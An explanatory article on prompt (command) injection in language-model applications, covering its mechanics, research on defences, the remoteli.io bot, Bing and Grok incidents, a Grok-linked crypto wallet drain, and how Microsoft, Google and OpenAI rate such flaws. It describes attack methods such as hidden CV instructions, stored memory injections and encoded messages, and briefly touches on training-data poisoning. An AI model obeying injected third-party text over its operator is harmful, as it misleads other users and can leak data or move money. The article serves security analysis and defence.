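# Command injection in language-model applications: when one person's text changes what other users see

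## How injected instructions reach another person's screen

Command injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. The attacker places instructions in text that the model will read, and the model follows them instead of doing what the software's operator intended. The attack is better known as prompt injection. In 2023, Microsoft adopted the term "command injection" for a similar category that is not limited to text.

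David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter whose software asks a model to score each CV against a job's requirements. One candidate has added a line to their CV, hidden from human readers, that tells the model to approve the application. If the model follows it, the recruiter sees a recommendation that the candidate in effect wrote. The recruiter is the "other user" here, meaning someone who sees or is affected by the output but did not write the injected instructions.

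### One sequence of tokens

A language model's only input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words converted into numbers. From that sequence it predicts the next token, adds it to the end, and repeats until the answer is complete. An application has to put anything the model should take into account into that sequence.

The input to an assistant that answers questions about a company's products starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions on what to cover and what to refuse, followed by the customer's question. Before the model runs, the application also searches a database or the web for relevant passages and adds them to the input, a step called retrieval. Almost anyone could have written those passages, including a stranger who once edited a help page.

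Developers built applications on GPT-3, OpenAI's main model in 2022, by joining a prompt written in advance to whatever the user typed, as the software developer Simon Willison described in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). Newer models take input in which each part is labelled as system prompt, user message or tool output (which includes retrieved web pages), and their developers train them to give the labels different authority. The labels help, but they are tokens in the same sequence as the text they mark. When GPT-4 arrived with a separate system prompt, Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, used that prompt to tell the model to translate into French, and after some experimenting found a user message that made it produce pirate English instead.

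Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied how labels affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped identical web text in different labels and trained small classifiers to identify the label from that activity. Because the text was always the same, the classifiers could learn only the label's effect. The researchers then tested them on text whose style and label disagreed. Text that sounded like a user's was classified as a user's, even when it was labeled as tool output. Across 1,000 attempts to make an AI agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts in which the model follows the injected instructions) rose from 2% at the lowest level of confusion measured by the classifiers to 70% at the highest.

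The labels and the training do have some value. In another experiment by Ye and colleagues, ordinary injections in a web page worked 0–2% of the time on every model but one, where they worked 26% of the time. Ye and colleagues suspect that the low rates are due to models having memorised familiar attacks, which would explain why human testers with time to adapt still get through.

*Defending against prompt injection with structured queries (StruQ) and preference optimization (SecAlign)* (2025), an AIhub article by the developers of those two defences, attributes prompt injection to two causes. Nothing in the input marks which instruction is the intended one, and training has taught models to follow instructions wherever they appear. Researchers can measure how well a given model separates instructions from data. The test used in *ASIDE* (2025) has 9,160 pairs of an instruction and some data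 to apply it to. The tester inserts an unrelated instruction into one part or the other, and a model scores well if it follows the inserted instruction when it is among the instructions and ignores it when it is in the data. The score measures only a tendency, which is weaker protection than a rule that the software enforces. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) likewise describes delimiters, role labels and written warnings as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary.

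### Discovery and naming

Preamble, an AI security startup in Pittsburgh, found the flaw while testing GPT-3 and reported it privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. OpenAI confirmed receipt within 30 minutes, according to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Preamble kept the report private until 22 September. Its chief executive, Jeremy McHugh, recalls in Preamble's *5 Years of Defending AI* (2026) that in a patent application he named the flaw "Command Injection" after the older attacks on ordinary software.

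The other name appeared almost at once. On 13 May 2022 a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, asked whether services built on GPT-3 were open to something like SQL injection, "a prompt-injection attack". Willison (2025) credits that post with coining the term, though few people seem to have noticed it. In September, Riley Goodside publicly demonstrated the attack by asking GPT-3 to translate into French a passage that contained an instruction to print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning to the prompt that the passage might contain trick directions. Willison wrote up the demonstration the next day, 12 September, and proposed the name "prompt injection", which stuck. *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (Selvi, 2022), an outside account from that December, gives the same order of events: a private report in May and public release in September.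 In November 2022, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) divided the attacks into "goal hijacking", which replaces the model's task, and "prompt leaking", which makes the model reveal its instructions.

McHugh argues that the flaw could exist only once OpenAI had trained its models to follow instructions, as it did with InstructGPT in January 2022. A model that merely continues text has no rules to override. This seems mostly right, but Preamble's own paper complicates it. In *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples*, Branch, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues (2022) tried 40 injections on GPT-3 and on three older models that fill in missing words and had no instruction training. They report an "injection accuracy" of 0.425 for BERT, one of the older models, and 0.675 for the other two. But BERT guesses a missing word from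 the surrounding text, so its answer may have changed only because the injection added words to that text. Selvi has a better counterexample. He gave GPT-3 a task through worked examples, with no instruction, and showed that user input containing different examples could divert it. Apparently, an attacker can target any part of the input that defines the task.

### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

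Both Preamble and Willison had in mind an older attack called SQL injection. Programs use SQL to query databases, and a carelessly written website may build a query by joining fixed text to a name that a visitor typed. A visitor who types SQL instead of a name can end that query early and add their own command, such as one that deletes a table.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer sends the database a query with a blank in it, and the database works out the query's structure before the blank is filled, so whatever the visitor typed can only be a value. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) stresses that this solution never depended on recognising malicious queries. It therefore works even on attacks nobody has seen before.

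In September 2022, Willison hoped that language models would have separate slots for instructions and data. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already had both and was still vulnerable to injection. In April 2023, Willison added a note that the idea looked extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to implement on the current architecture.

The comparison with SQL injection fails because SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell a command from a value. Natural language has no such grammar, and inside the model, as David C puts it, there is "only ever 'next token'". The task also makes separation harder. A database can store a name without the name affecting what the query does, but a summary of an e-mail has to depend on the e-mail, and no setting lets the e-mail's facts shape the summary while preventing its instructions from doing so.

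Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this into a theorem. Suppose an ideal observer looks at one of the model's internal vectors and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text, each equally likely beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}\right)$$

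where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two populations of vectors lie. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. At a TV of 0.9 even the ideal observer errs 5% of the time, and only at exactly 1 does the error vanish.

Instructions and data certainly overlap at the input layer, where words like "you" and "write" get the same vector in both. This proves little, since nobody expected a single word to reveal who wrote it. In the deeper layers, where context has changed the vectors, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap instead of proving it. The role-label experiments of Ye and colleagues make the assumption plausible, because they found imitation and original in the same region of the model's internal space. The theorem's security property is also narrower than the paper's headline. It says that rewording or re-encoding a text without changing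 its meaning must not change decisions about refusals, tool use, routing and writes to memory. It does not cover the wording of a summary.

The theorem does not apply to designs that enforce a separation, for instance by processing trusted and untrusted text in separate networks or by leaving decisions about actions to ordinary software outside the model. Google DeepMind's CaMeL does the latter. Willison (2025) explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that one model turns the user's request into a small program without seeing untrusted text, a second model with no access to tools reads that text, and an interpreter checks where each piece of data may go. He calls CaMeL the first credible mitigation he has seen that doesn't just add more AI, but he worries that users would have to write and maintain the security policies.

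CaMeL seems to help less against manipulated summaries than against file theft. Its interpreter can stop an e-mail from going to an unknown address. But if the user asked for a summary, showing it is a permitted action, and the model that wrote it has read the attacker's text.

David C proposes dropping the SQL comparison and treating the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C regards language models as "inherently confusable". He argues that operators can only make attacks less likely and less harmful, and should not use a model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

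### Direct, indirect and stored injection

In direct injection, the attacker types the instructions into the application, as Goodside did. In indirect injection, the instructions are in material that the application reads while serving someone else, such as a web page or an e-mail. Stored injection is indirect injection kept in a database or in an assistant's memory, where it can affect many later answers. OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of software vulnerabilities, includes a stored case among the scenarios in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* (2025). An attacker edits a document in a repository that an application searches, and a user whose question brings up that document gets a misleading answer.

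The attacker may not be malicious, or even know they are attacking anything. In another OWASP scenario, a company puts an instruction in a job advertisement to catch applications written by AI. The instruction then takes effect in the AI tool of an applicant who only wanted help with a résumé.

Kai Greshake and colleagues introduced the term indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). Until then, they wrote, everyone had assumed that the person attacking the model was the person using it. They built mock applications on OpenAI's models, with simulated search, e-mail and memory, and also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read the page a user had open in the Edge browser. They placed instructions in such a page that made Bing Chat summarise search results wrongly and, in another test, deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. They also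 told it to avoid The New York Times as a source. When a tester then asked about the newspaper, Bing Chat answered that it had lost its credibility and ran searches to support the claim. In most cases the effect lasted for the rest of the conversation. Bing Chat blocked some instructions when a user typed them but not when they came from the page.

An early demonstration of stored injection used a mock assistant on GPT-4. The assistant read an injected text that made it adopt a pirate accent, and it saved part of that text to its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation, and then the accent returned.

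These demonstrations did not include success rates. In the Bing tests, the researchers also opened the pages themselves, using copies stored on their own machines. This was responsible, since a public page could have affected strangers, but the tests don't show how often a stranger's assistant would have come across the text. In tests on a code-completion tool, the injections worked much less well inside larger programs.

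Injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model produce what its safety rules forbid. Willison (2024) separates the two with a test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*. Unless someone has joined trusted text to untrusted text, "it's not prompt injection". A person who gets a chatbot to give forbidden advice has attacked the model's own rules, and is normally the only one to read the result. OWASP instead treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison's distinction is more useful for working out who is harmed, although the same text can involve both. Greshake and colleagues, for example, used jailbreaking techniques inside the injection that produced the wrong summaries.

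The other related problem is plain false information. If a web page says that a shop closed last year and an assistant repeats it, the assistant has trusted a bad source, as a person might, but nobody has given it an instruction. OWASP lists misinformation and the poisoning of training data as separate risks from injection. Real cases can involve both false information and injection. The academic Mark Riedl put a note to Bing on his profile page, invisible to human visitors, asking it to mention his expertise in time travel, and Bing then described him that way when asked about him. The claim was false, but this was an injection because the note told the model what to say. If an ordinary biography had made the same claim, Bing might have repeated it too, but an injection detector, a classifier that looks for unauthorised instructions, would not have flagged it.

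### What has to happen before another user is affected

For injected text to change what somebody else sees, four things have to happen in order:

1. **Intake.** The application puts the attacker's text into the model's input.
2. **Compliance.** The model follows the text.
3. **No interception.** No filter, rule or human reviewer stops the text on the way in or the answer on the way out.
4. **Exposure.** The application shows the output to someone other than the attacker, or uses it on them.

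The chance of an affected answer is the product of the four probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps having happened. Suppose, for illustration, that a poisoned page turns up in 2% of relevant searches, the model follows it half the time, the filters miss a fifth of those cases, and the application displays everything that gets through. The chance is then 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.002, or one answer in 500. That is a small risk for one user, but a service that handles 100,000 such searches would show about 200 altered answers because of a single page that took a few minutes to write.

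A laboratory attack success rate usually measures only compliance, because the tester gives the text directly to the model, which sets intake to 1. A 50% rate in such a test can correspond to a tiny rate in deployment if the text seldom reaches the model, or to a large one if the text is in a document that the application consults for every question.

The shortage of recorded incidents is hard to interpret for the same reason. OWASP's list of August 2026 ranks prompt injection first among the risks of language-model applications, yet Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that it would not make the top ten on raw incident counts. OWASP attributes this to security teams fighting it hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may well be true, but the count would also be low if most attacks failed at some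 step before reaching another user, or if the people who got the altered answers never found out.

Exposure depends more on the design of the application than on the model. Willison argued in April 2023 that tricking an application into odd behavior is not a serious problem if only the person who sent the text sees the output. For example, if a translation app talks like a pirate only to the user who asked for it, nobody is harmed. The user might extract the system prompt, but Willison advises treating system prompts as public anyway. He saw the danger in applications that give the model tools, where an injected e-mail could make an assistant forward private messages, and in search engines like Bing, where Riedl's note changed what other people read about him.

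A model's output can affect people who never see it. Selvi describes a forum that uses a model to check whether each new post is hate speech. The author of an abusive post adds an instruction to answer "no", and the model does. Only the forum's software reads that answer, but it then shows the post to the other members.

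## Reply bots on Twitter and X: the 2022 job bot and Grok in 2025

When a chatbot replies in public, direct injection can reach other users immediately, because anyone can write to the chatbot and read its replies to others.

### The remoteli.io bot

In September 2022, Remoteli.io, a website that collects openings for remote jobs, had a Twitter bot that ran on GPT-3. The bot's profile presented it as a helper for finding such jobs, but according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), it normally answered tweets with generic statements about the benefits of remote work.

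Like other GPT-3 applications of the time, the bot combined a stranger's tweet with a fixed instruction. It then posted GPT-3's answer as a public reply under the company's name. Willison wrote that any mention of "remote work" triggered the bot, while Ars Technica described it as replying to tweets directed at it. Either way, anyone with a Twitter account could put text into the model's input.

On 15 September, four days after Goodside's demonstration, a few Twitter users found that the same trick worked on the bot. One of them got it to reveal its standing instruction, which was to respond "with a positive attitude towards remote work in the 'we' form". GPT-3 could have made this up, but the bot's other replies were consistent with it. When someone demanded a threat against the president, the bot answered that "we will overthrow the president if he does not support remote work". The threat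 came from the user's instruction, while the "we" and the enthusiasm for remote work apparently came from the operator's, so the injection hadn't fully replaced the original task. This was arguably worse for the company than a full replacement, because the threat was made in the company's own voice.

Other users got the bot to draw pictures with text characters and accept responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The technology news site The Decoder also lists threats against users, false news and a claim that members of Congress were serial killers.

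The practice spread within hours, and Ars Technica reported that hundreds of people tried it. They needed no programming, only the ability to "type exploits in plain English", as Willison put it in a comment quoted in Gizmodo's *Users Exploit a Twitter Remote Work Bot to Claim Responsibility*. In a Twitter exchange that Parecki (2022) archived, one person supposed that the attackers opened with a stock phrase about remote jobs because the bot required it. Willison thought they were mainly copying it from each other, and wasn't sure it had ever been necessary.

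The operator shut the bot down late the same day, which is the operator's only response on record. Willison also dates the bot's release to 15 September, which would mean it ran for less than a day. OpenAI did not immediately answer Gizmodo's request for comment.

The people who typed the instructions were not harmed, since they knew what they had asked for and got a joke to share. But every reply appeared under the company's name. The Decoder judged that some of the posts broke Twitter's rules and should have led to a ban, which would have applied to the bot's account rather than the pranksters'.

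The harm to readers is less clear. Someone who saw the whole thread could read the instruction just above the reply and understand what had happened, but someone who saw only the reply, say in a cropped screenshot, would see a recruitment business threatening the president. Few people can have believed that a job site destroyed a space shuttle, so the harm was probably slight. The AI Incident Database's *GPT-3-Based Twitter Bot Hijacked Using Prompt Injection Attacks* lists one named individual as harmed and no readers. But the attackers chose to make the posts absurd, and could as easily have made the bot post a plausible lie about a real employer, in which case readers would have been the main victims.

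### Grok's system prompt in 2025

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. On X (formerly Twitter), a user can tag Grok in a public post and it replies publicly. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes how, by the spring of 2025, people had been asking it for months to settle their arguments.

On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in answers to unrelated questions. In one example from 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025), a baseball podcast had asked for a player's statistics. The episode lasted a few hours.

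xAI explained itself in a post on X the following night. In the passage quoted by Gizmodo, the company dated "an unauthorized modification" of the reply bot's prompt to about 3:15 that Wednesday morning, Pacific time. The change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, which xAI called a violation of its internal policies and core values. The company already had a review process for prompt changes, but someone had circumvented it, according to the statement in Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025).

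Many news organisations carried this account, but they all quoted the same statement, so their agreement confirms only what xAI wrote. Part of the account is supported by what users saw. Grok raised the same subject in unrelated conversations with different people at about the same time, which a change to the shared prompt would produce and a message from one user could hardly have done. Grok also told one user that it had been "instructed by my creators at xAI" to address the topic, in a reply that SpaceDaily reproduces. Chatbots can invent explanations for their behaviour, although Grok at least had the system prompt in its input when it answered. Its reply could not show whether anyone had approved the instruction, so only xAI's statement supports the claim that the change was unauthorised.

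Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* that a similar incident had happened in February, when Grok briefly blocked results saying that Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, attributed this to an employee who had changed the prompt without approval. By the company's account, staff had bypassed its controls twice in about three months.

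After the May incident, xAI promised extra checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, and a 24-hour monitoring team. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts, and has since posted them on GitHub (The Decoder, 2025). xAI didn't say what had happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

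Despite these measures, Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July and called itself "MechaHitler". This time xAI blamed an outdated instruction, accidentally included in the system prompt, that made Grok mirror the tone and context of the posts it was answering, even extremist ones, as reported in The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*. Musk, quoted by PolitiFact, said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. The two explanations are consistent, because an instruction to match a post's tone gives the person who wrote the post more control over the answer. Since the mistake was in the shared prompt, it increased the influence of every public message Grok answered.

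xAI deleted an instruction from the prompt on 8 July, according to Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). A post from Grok's account also announced that xAI had acted to block hate speech before it reached X. PolitiFact asked the company what steps it was taking and got no reply.

### Malicious links in Grok's replies

On 3 September 2025 Nati Tal, a researcher at the security firm Guardio Labs, described on X how scammers were using Grok to distribute links. X limits paid ads to text, images and video because an ad can reach a large audience. The ads in the campaigns Tal found were videos that used sexual content as bait, and they attracted hundreds of thousands of impressions, according to The Hacker News' *Grok AI to Bypass Ad Protections* (2025).

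The scammers placed their link in a minor part of the ad that X did not scan. ThaiCERT's *Malicious Actors Exploit X’s Grok AI to Spread Harmful Links* (2025) explains that they then used a second account to ask Grok under the ad where the video came from. Grok read the ad's details, found the link and posted it in full in its reply.

This let the scammers place a link that X kept out of the ad directly below it, in a reply from an account that readers had some reason to trust. SecureWorld's *Hackers Exploit Grok AI to Spread Malware Through Promoted Ads* (2025) stresses that the scammers used Grok's trusted status on the platform. Someone who would never click on a link from an unknown advertiser might click on the same link when the platform's own assistant gives it as the answer to a question.

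Tal named the technique "Grokking" and reported it to X, according to ForkLog. X does not appear to have announced a fix.

### How far each route reaches

Each hostile tweet to the job bot changed one reply, so changing 300 replies took 300 tweets. The attack stopped when people lost interest or the bot went offline. An edited system prompt, by contrast, is part of the input for every reply until someone removes the edit. Not every reply will visibly change, and there is no published count of altered replies for May 2025. But if a bot hypothetically answers 10,000 questions an hour and the new instruction shows in one answer out of 20, a single edit alters 500 replies an hour, all sent to people who did nothing to cause the change.

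Like the hostile tweets, the link scheme changed only one reply at a time, but each reply sat under an ad that the scammers had paid to show widely. The number of readers affected is roughly the number of altered replies times the readers of each, and the scammers used the ads to try to increase the readers of each reply. Guardio counted impressions of the ads, so fewer people will have opened the replies, and fewer still will have clicked the links.

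The routes also differ in how easily a reader can notice them. On Twitter, the hostile instruction was usually visible just above the bot's answer. Readers don't see the system prompt, and Platformer treats changes to it as a sometimes invisible way for a chatbot's makers to work against its users. People noticed the May edit within hours because it was so clumsy. An instruction that only slightly changed answers to relevant questions could have lasted much longer. The February change was closer to that, but X users still found it. Publishing the prompt makes such changes easier to find, if the published version is the one in use.

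### Which cases are command injection

Only the remoteli.io case is clearly command injection in the strict sense. Strangers with no authority over the bot put instructions into text that the bot was only supposed to reply to, and the model followed those instructions.

The May 2025 case is harder to classify, but it is better described as tampering by an insider than as injection. Read literally, the definition does cover it, since someone got an instruction into the model's input and the model departed from what xAI says it intended. However, Grok was following its system prompt, as a model is supposed to. It also isn't injection by Willison's test, because someone altered the trusted text itself rather than joining untrusted text to it. The remedy is to control who can edit the prompt file; even a perfect injection detector on users' messages would have found nothing. If xAI's account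 is right, the July failure isn't injection either, although some users may well have exploited the faulty instruction with injections of their own.

In the link scheme, the text in the ad was an address and contained no instruction. An honest user could have asked Grok the same question, and Grok answered it correctly. The scheme is closer to the "confused deputy" that David C describes. The scammers weren't allowed to put a link in an ad, so they got a program with more privileges to publish it for them. This seems much easier to fix than injection, since X could run its existing link checks on the unscanned part of the ad and on Grok's replies, without having to work out whether any text is an instruction.

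### Public bots in 2026

In August 2026, X users got Grok to post a false accusation of a serious crime against Musk and a call for his assassination. Grok was repeating text that the users had written in their own profiles, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026). The phrase "prompt-injection glitch" is Grok's own, and a chatbot's diagnosis of itself is poor evidence. It was injection if the profiles also contained orders that Grok obeyed. If they contained only the statements, and users asked Grok to repeat them, the method was the same as in the September scheme, with these statements in place of a link. The effect on Musk and readers was the same either way. xAI does not appear to have announced any change in response.

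Other programs can read a bot's public replies and act on them, as happened in May 2026. Grok had a cryptocurrency wallet, and an automated trading agent called Bankrbot could move money out of it. An attacker sent Grok an encoded message on X. Grok posted the decoded text, which was an instruction to Bankrbot to send tokens, and Bankrbot sent them. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026) puts the loss at 3 billion tokens, worth between $150,000 and $200,000.

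Decoding a message is a normal request for a chatbot, and Grok's reply would have been harmless on its own. The damage occurred because Bankrbot treated a public post by Grok as an order from the wallet's owner. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* calls this a "handoff from language to authority". For Bankrbot, it was command injection, because the order came from someone with no right to give it. Like the link scammers, the attacker exploited trust in Grok, but this time the trust was built into a bot that could spend money without anyone's approval.

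## When a changed answer counts as a security flaw: Microsoft's severity rules

When someone reports a flaw to a software company, its security staff decide whether it is a vulnerability and, if so, how severe. Their decision affects how soon engineers fix it and whether the finder gets a reward. Microsoft's Security Response Center makes these decisions using published tables that it calls its "bug bar". The theft of tokens through Bankrbot would be easy to classify, but an injection is harder to classify when its only effect is that somebody reads a different answer.

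### The rules of August 2023

In August 2023 Microsoft added AI categories to its severity rules, known as the bug bar. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* defined command injection as the ability to inject instructions that make a model "deviate from its intended behavior". The instructions could be in text or an image.

Microsoft did not count getting text into a prompt as a vulnerability by itself. Anyone who types a question into a chatbot does that, as does the author of any web page that a search assistant reads, so counting it would have classed every such product as vulnerable. Microsoft also required a substantial change in what the model did. Irrelevant information did not count, but an instruction that made the model perform a completely different task did. Many real cases fall between these examples. The remoteli.io bot was still promoting remote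 work when it threatened the president, and a model that leaves one company's product out of a summary is still doing the task it was given.

Microsoft next considered who was affected. This exposure, the last of the four steps that begin with intake, largely set the severity. If only the attacker saw the manipulated response, Microsoft considered the case out of scope and asked researchers to send it to the product's feedback channel, like any other non-security bug. Willison had argued in April that such tricks are not a serious problem. Microsoft assigned a higher severity to "cross-domain" command injection, in which the product showed the response directly to other users or used it to make decisions that affected them.

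The rule about decisions covers cases like Selvi's hate-speech filter, where the victims never see the model's answer. A rule based only on who reads the output would not cover these cases.

Microsoft still doesn't count a manipulation as a security flaw if it affects only the attacker. TecnetOne, a technology vendor, describes a dispute between Microsoft and the researcher John Russell, who had reported several ways to manipulate Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant. Microsoft replied that the effects stayed within the user's own session and gave no unauthorised access to data. Russell considered any manipulation beyond the intended limits a security concern. Microsoft has the better argument if the effects did stay in that session, because nobody else was affected.

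### From vulnerability to "content-related issue"

By November 2024, Microsoft had rewritten the table. It now used the more common name, prompt injection, and treated mere influence on a model's output as a "content-related issue". Microsoft has since put content into the document's title, and as of June 2026 the rules for prompt injection were these:

- **Critical:** an attacker can extract another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything.
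- **Important:** the attacker can do the same, but only if the user does something, such as clicking a link.
- **No severity rating:** the attacker can only influence or manipulate the output.

Microsoft has also narrowed the definition. Unintended output now counts as a vulnerability only if it results in "a specific security impact". In 2023, the unintended output was itself the vulnerability, and its severity depended on who saw it. Microsoft also no longer treats extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability, although this was one of the types it listed in 2023.

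Microsoft decides only whether a content-related issue is in scope for investigation. It considers the context, including the depth of the response and how the user interacted with the model. Its categories include incitement to violence, unequal treatment of demographic groups, and "Information Integrity", which covers false or misleading content created with intent to deceive. The job bot's threat would fit under incitement to violence. The injected claim that The New York Times had lost its credibility might fit under "Information Integrity" if the attacker's intent counts, because the model had no intent to deceive.

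Under the new rules, an injection's severity can oddly depend on whether software or a person acts on the manipulated output. In the example of the CV with the hidden line, if the recruiter's software invites the candidate to an interview by itself, the attacker has arguably performed a privileged action on the recruiter's behalf. If the recruiter reads the recommendation and sends the invitation, the attacker has only influenced some output. The same injection with the same result then gets no severity rating, because a person was deceived into acting on it. Under the 2023 rules, Microsoft would have given both cases a higher severity.

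The classification also determines payment. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $100 to $30,000 for flaws rated Moderate or higher, so an issue without a rating cannot qualify. The rules also explicitly exclude content-related issues, though researchers can still report them through the same portal by choosing "AI derived harm" as the impact. For inference manipulation, the category that includes prompt injection, a complete report earns $1,000 to $8,000 depending on severity. The programme pays up to $20,000 for "command injection", but it lists this with SQL injection, so the term presumably refers to the older attack on ordinary software.

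### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also change a model's answers by tampering with its training. In 2023 Microsoft distinguished model poisoning, which alters the architecture, training code or settings, from data poisoning, which alters the training data. It judged both, like command injection, by who saw the changed content. The November 2024 version of the rules kept that test for poisoning and rated it Critical if it changed content shown to other users. By then, Microsoft classed an injection with the same effect as only a content-related issue.

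Three facts support treating poisoning more severely than injection. A poisoned model can give altered answers to all its users until someone replaces it, while an injection affects only the requests that include the injected text. Tampering with training code normally requires a break-in. Microsoft also required evidence that the finished model showed the effect and that the poisoning caused it.

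But these reasons justify only a difference of degree. Data poisoning does not require a break-in. An attacker can edit a public page and wait for a developer to collect it for training, which is the same act as editing a page that an assistant will retrieve. A stored injection in a frequently used document can also reach more people than a poisoned model that misbehaves only when a rare phrase appears. If an application consults the document for 10% of its questions and follows the injection half the time, the injection alters 5% of all answers. A backdoor triggered by one question in 10,000 alters at most 0.01%. Microsoft could have rated both attacks by how many people they affect and for how long, instead of by the stage at which the attacker intervened.

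Microsoft has since removed the inconsistency by withdrawing the stricter rule. It dropped "Model Manipulation" from the Copilot bounty awards on 16 September 2025 to match the classification, and the 2026 version has no table for poisoning. Microsoft does not appear to have explained why. Some cases may still count under its rules for ordinary software, because the 2023 announcement classed direct changes to a model's stored weights as tampering.

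### Two Copilot flaws from 2026

Microsoft's handling of reports gives some idea of how it applies the table. In January 2026 the security firm Permiso told Microsoft that text in an e-mail could make Copilot add a false security alert to its summary. Permiso's *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH* also describes tests in which Copilot put information from recent internal messages into a link in the summary, and clicking it could send that information to the attacker. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour within five days and completed the fix on 11 March.

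The official record in the vulnerability database GCVE (2026) describes "AI command injection" that allows an attacker to disclose information, but does not mention the false alert. Microsoft's severity table for Windows would explain this. If a flaw combines with intended behaviour to produce a worse kind of flaw, Microsoft rates it as the worse kind. Copilot is meant to search messages and show links, and combined with the injection, these features could leak data. It is unclear whether Microsoft would have issued a record for the false alert alone.

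The second case is a possible example of Microsoft treating altered output as a vulnerability. In June 2026 Microsoft published an advisory on a command injection flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that it had already fixed. It called the flaw "tampering" and rated it Critical, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. (In computer security, integrity means that nobody changes information or a system without authority.) But Microsoft did not publish what an attacker could change. If it was a stored file or a setting, the flaw may have allowed a privileged action, not just altered output.

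The rating itself is puzzling, because the attack required user interaction, which the AI table would make Important at most. The advisory also includes a score of 6.5 out of 10, or "medium", on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual industry standard. The version of CVSS used there calculates the impact of a flaw that stays within one component as

$$\text{Impact} = 6.42 \times \left[1 - (1-C)(1-I)(1-A)\right]$$

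where *C*, *I* and *A* are the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A high loss counts as 0.56 and no loss as 0. With only *I* at 0.56, the impact is about 3.6. Ease of exploitation adds about 2.8, and the formula rounds the total up to 6.5. If the flaw had exposed data without changing any, *C* and *I* would swap values and the score would be exactly the same. CVSS thus gives no reason to treat lost integrity as less serious than lost confidentiality. The dispute is over whether a manipulated answer counts as lost integrity at all.

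### Google, OpenAI and Red Hat

Google started a separate bounty programme for AI flaws in October 2025. According to heise's *Google: AI bug bounty programme pays up to 30,000 US dollars per bug*, Google accepts a prompt injection that the victim cannot see and that changes the state of the victim's account. Making Gemini, Google's assistant, look stupid is not enough. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports that prompt injections and jailbreaks are out of scope, which is too broad. Like Microsoft, Google classifies an injection mainly by what it achieves. The basic reward for changing a victim's account or data in a flagship product is up to $20,000.

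Two of Google's categories come closer to covering a changed answer. One is persistent manipulation of a victim's "AI environment", which might include saving an instruction in an assistant's memory, as some websites' "Summarize with AI" buttons try to do. The other is phishing through HTML that an attacker stores on a Google-branded page, where other users see it. To qualify, the deception must be convincing and the page must lack a warning about user-generated content. The attacker in this second category may do nothing more than change what other people read, so a convincing false alert in a Google assistant's answer seems like the same kind of problem.

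OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for risks that may not meet its criteria for a security vulnerability. The programme covers text from a third party that reliably hijacks a victim's AI agent and makes it leak sensitive information or perform a harmful action. A false sentence in a summary doesn't clearly count as an action. OpenAI excludes jailbreaks but may accept other flaws case by case if they provide a direct path to user harm and have a specific remedy, so some changed answers might qualify.

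OpenAI also requires a hijacking to work at least 50% of the time. This makes reports easier to check, but like a laboratory success rate, it measures only how often the model follows the injected instructions. An injection that works in 20% of attempts would fail the test, yet if 10,000 people's agents read a page containing it, about 2,000 of them would be hijacked.

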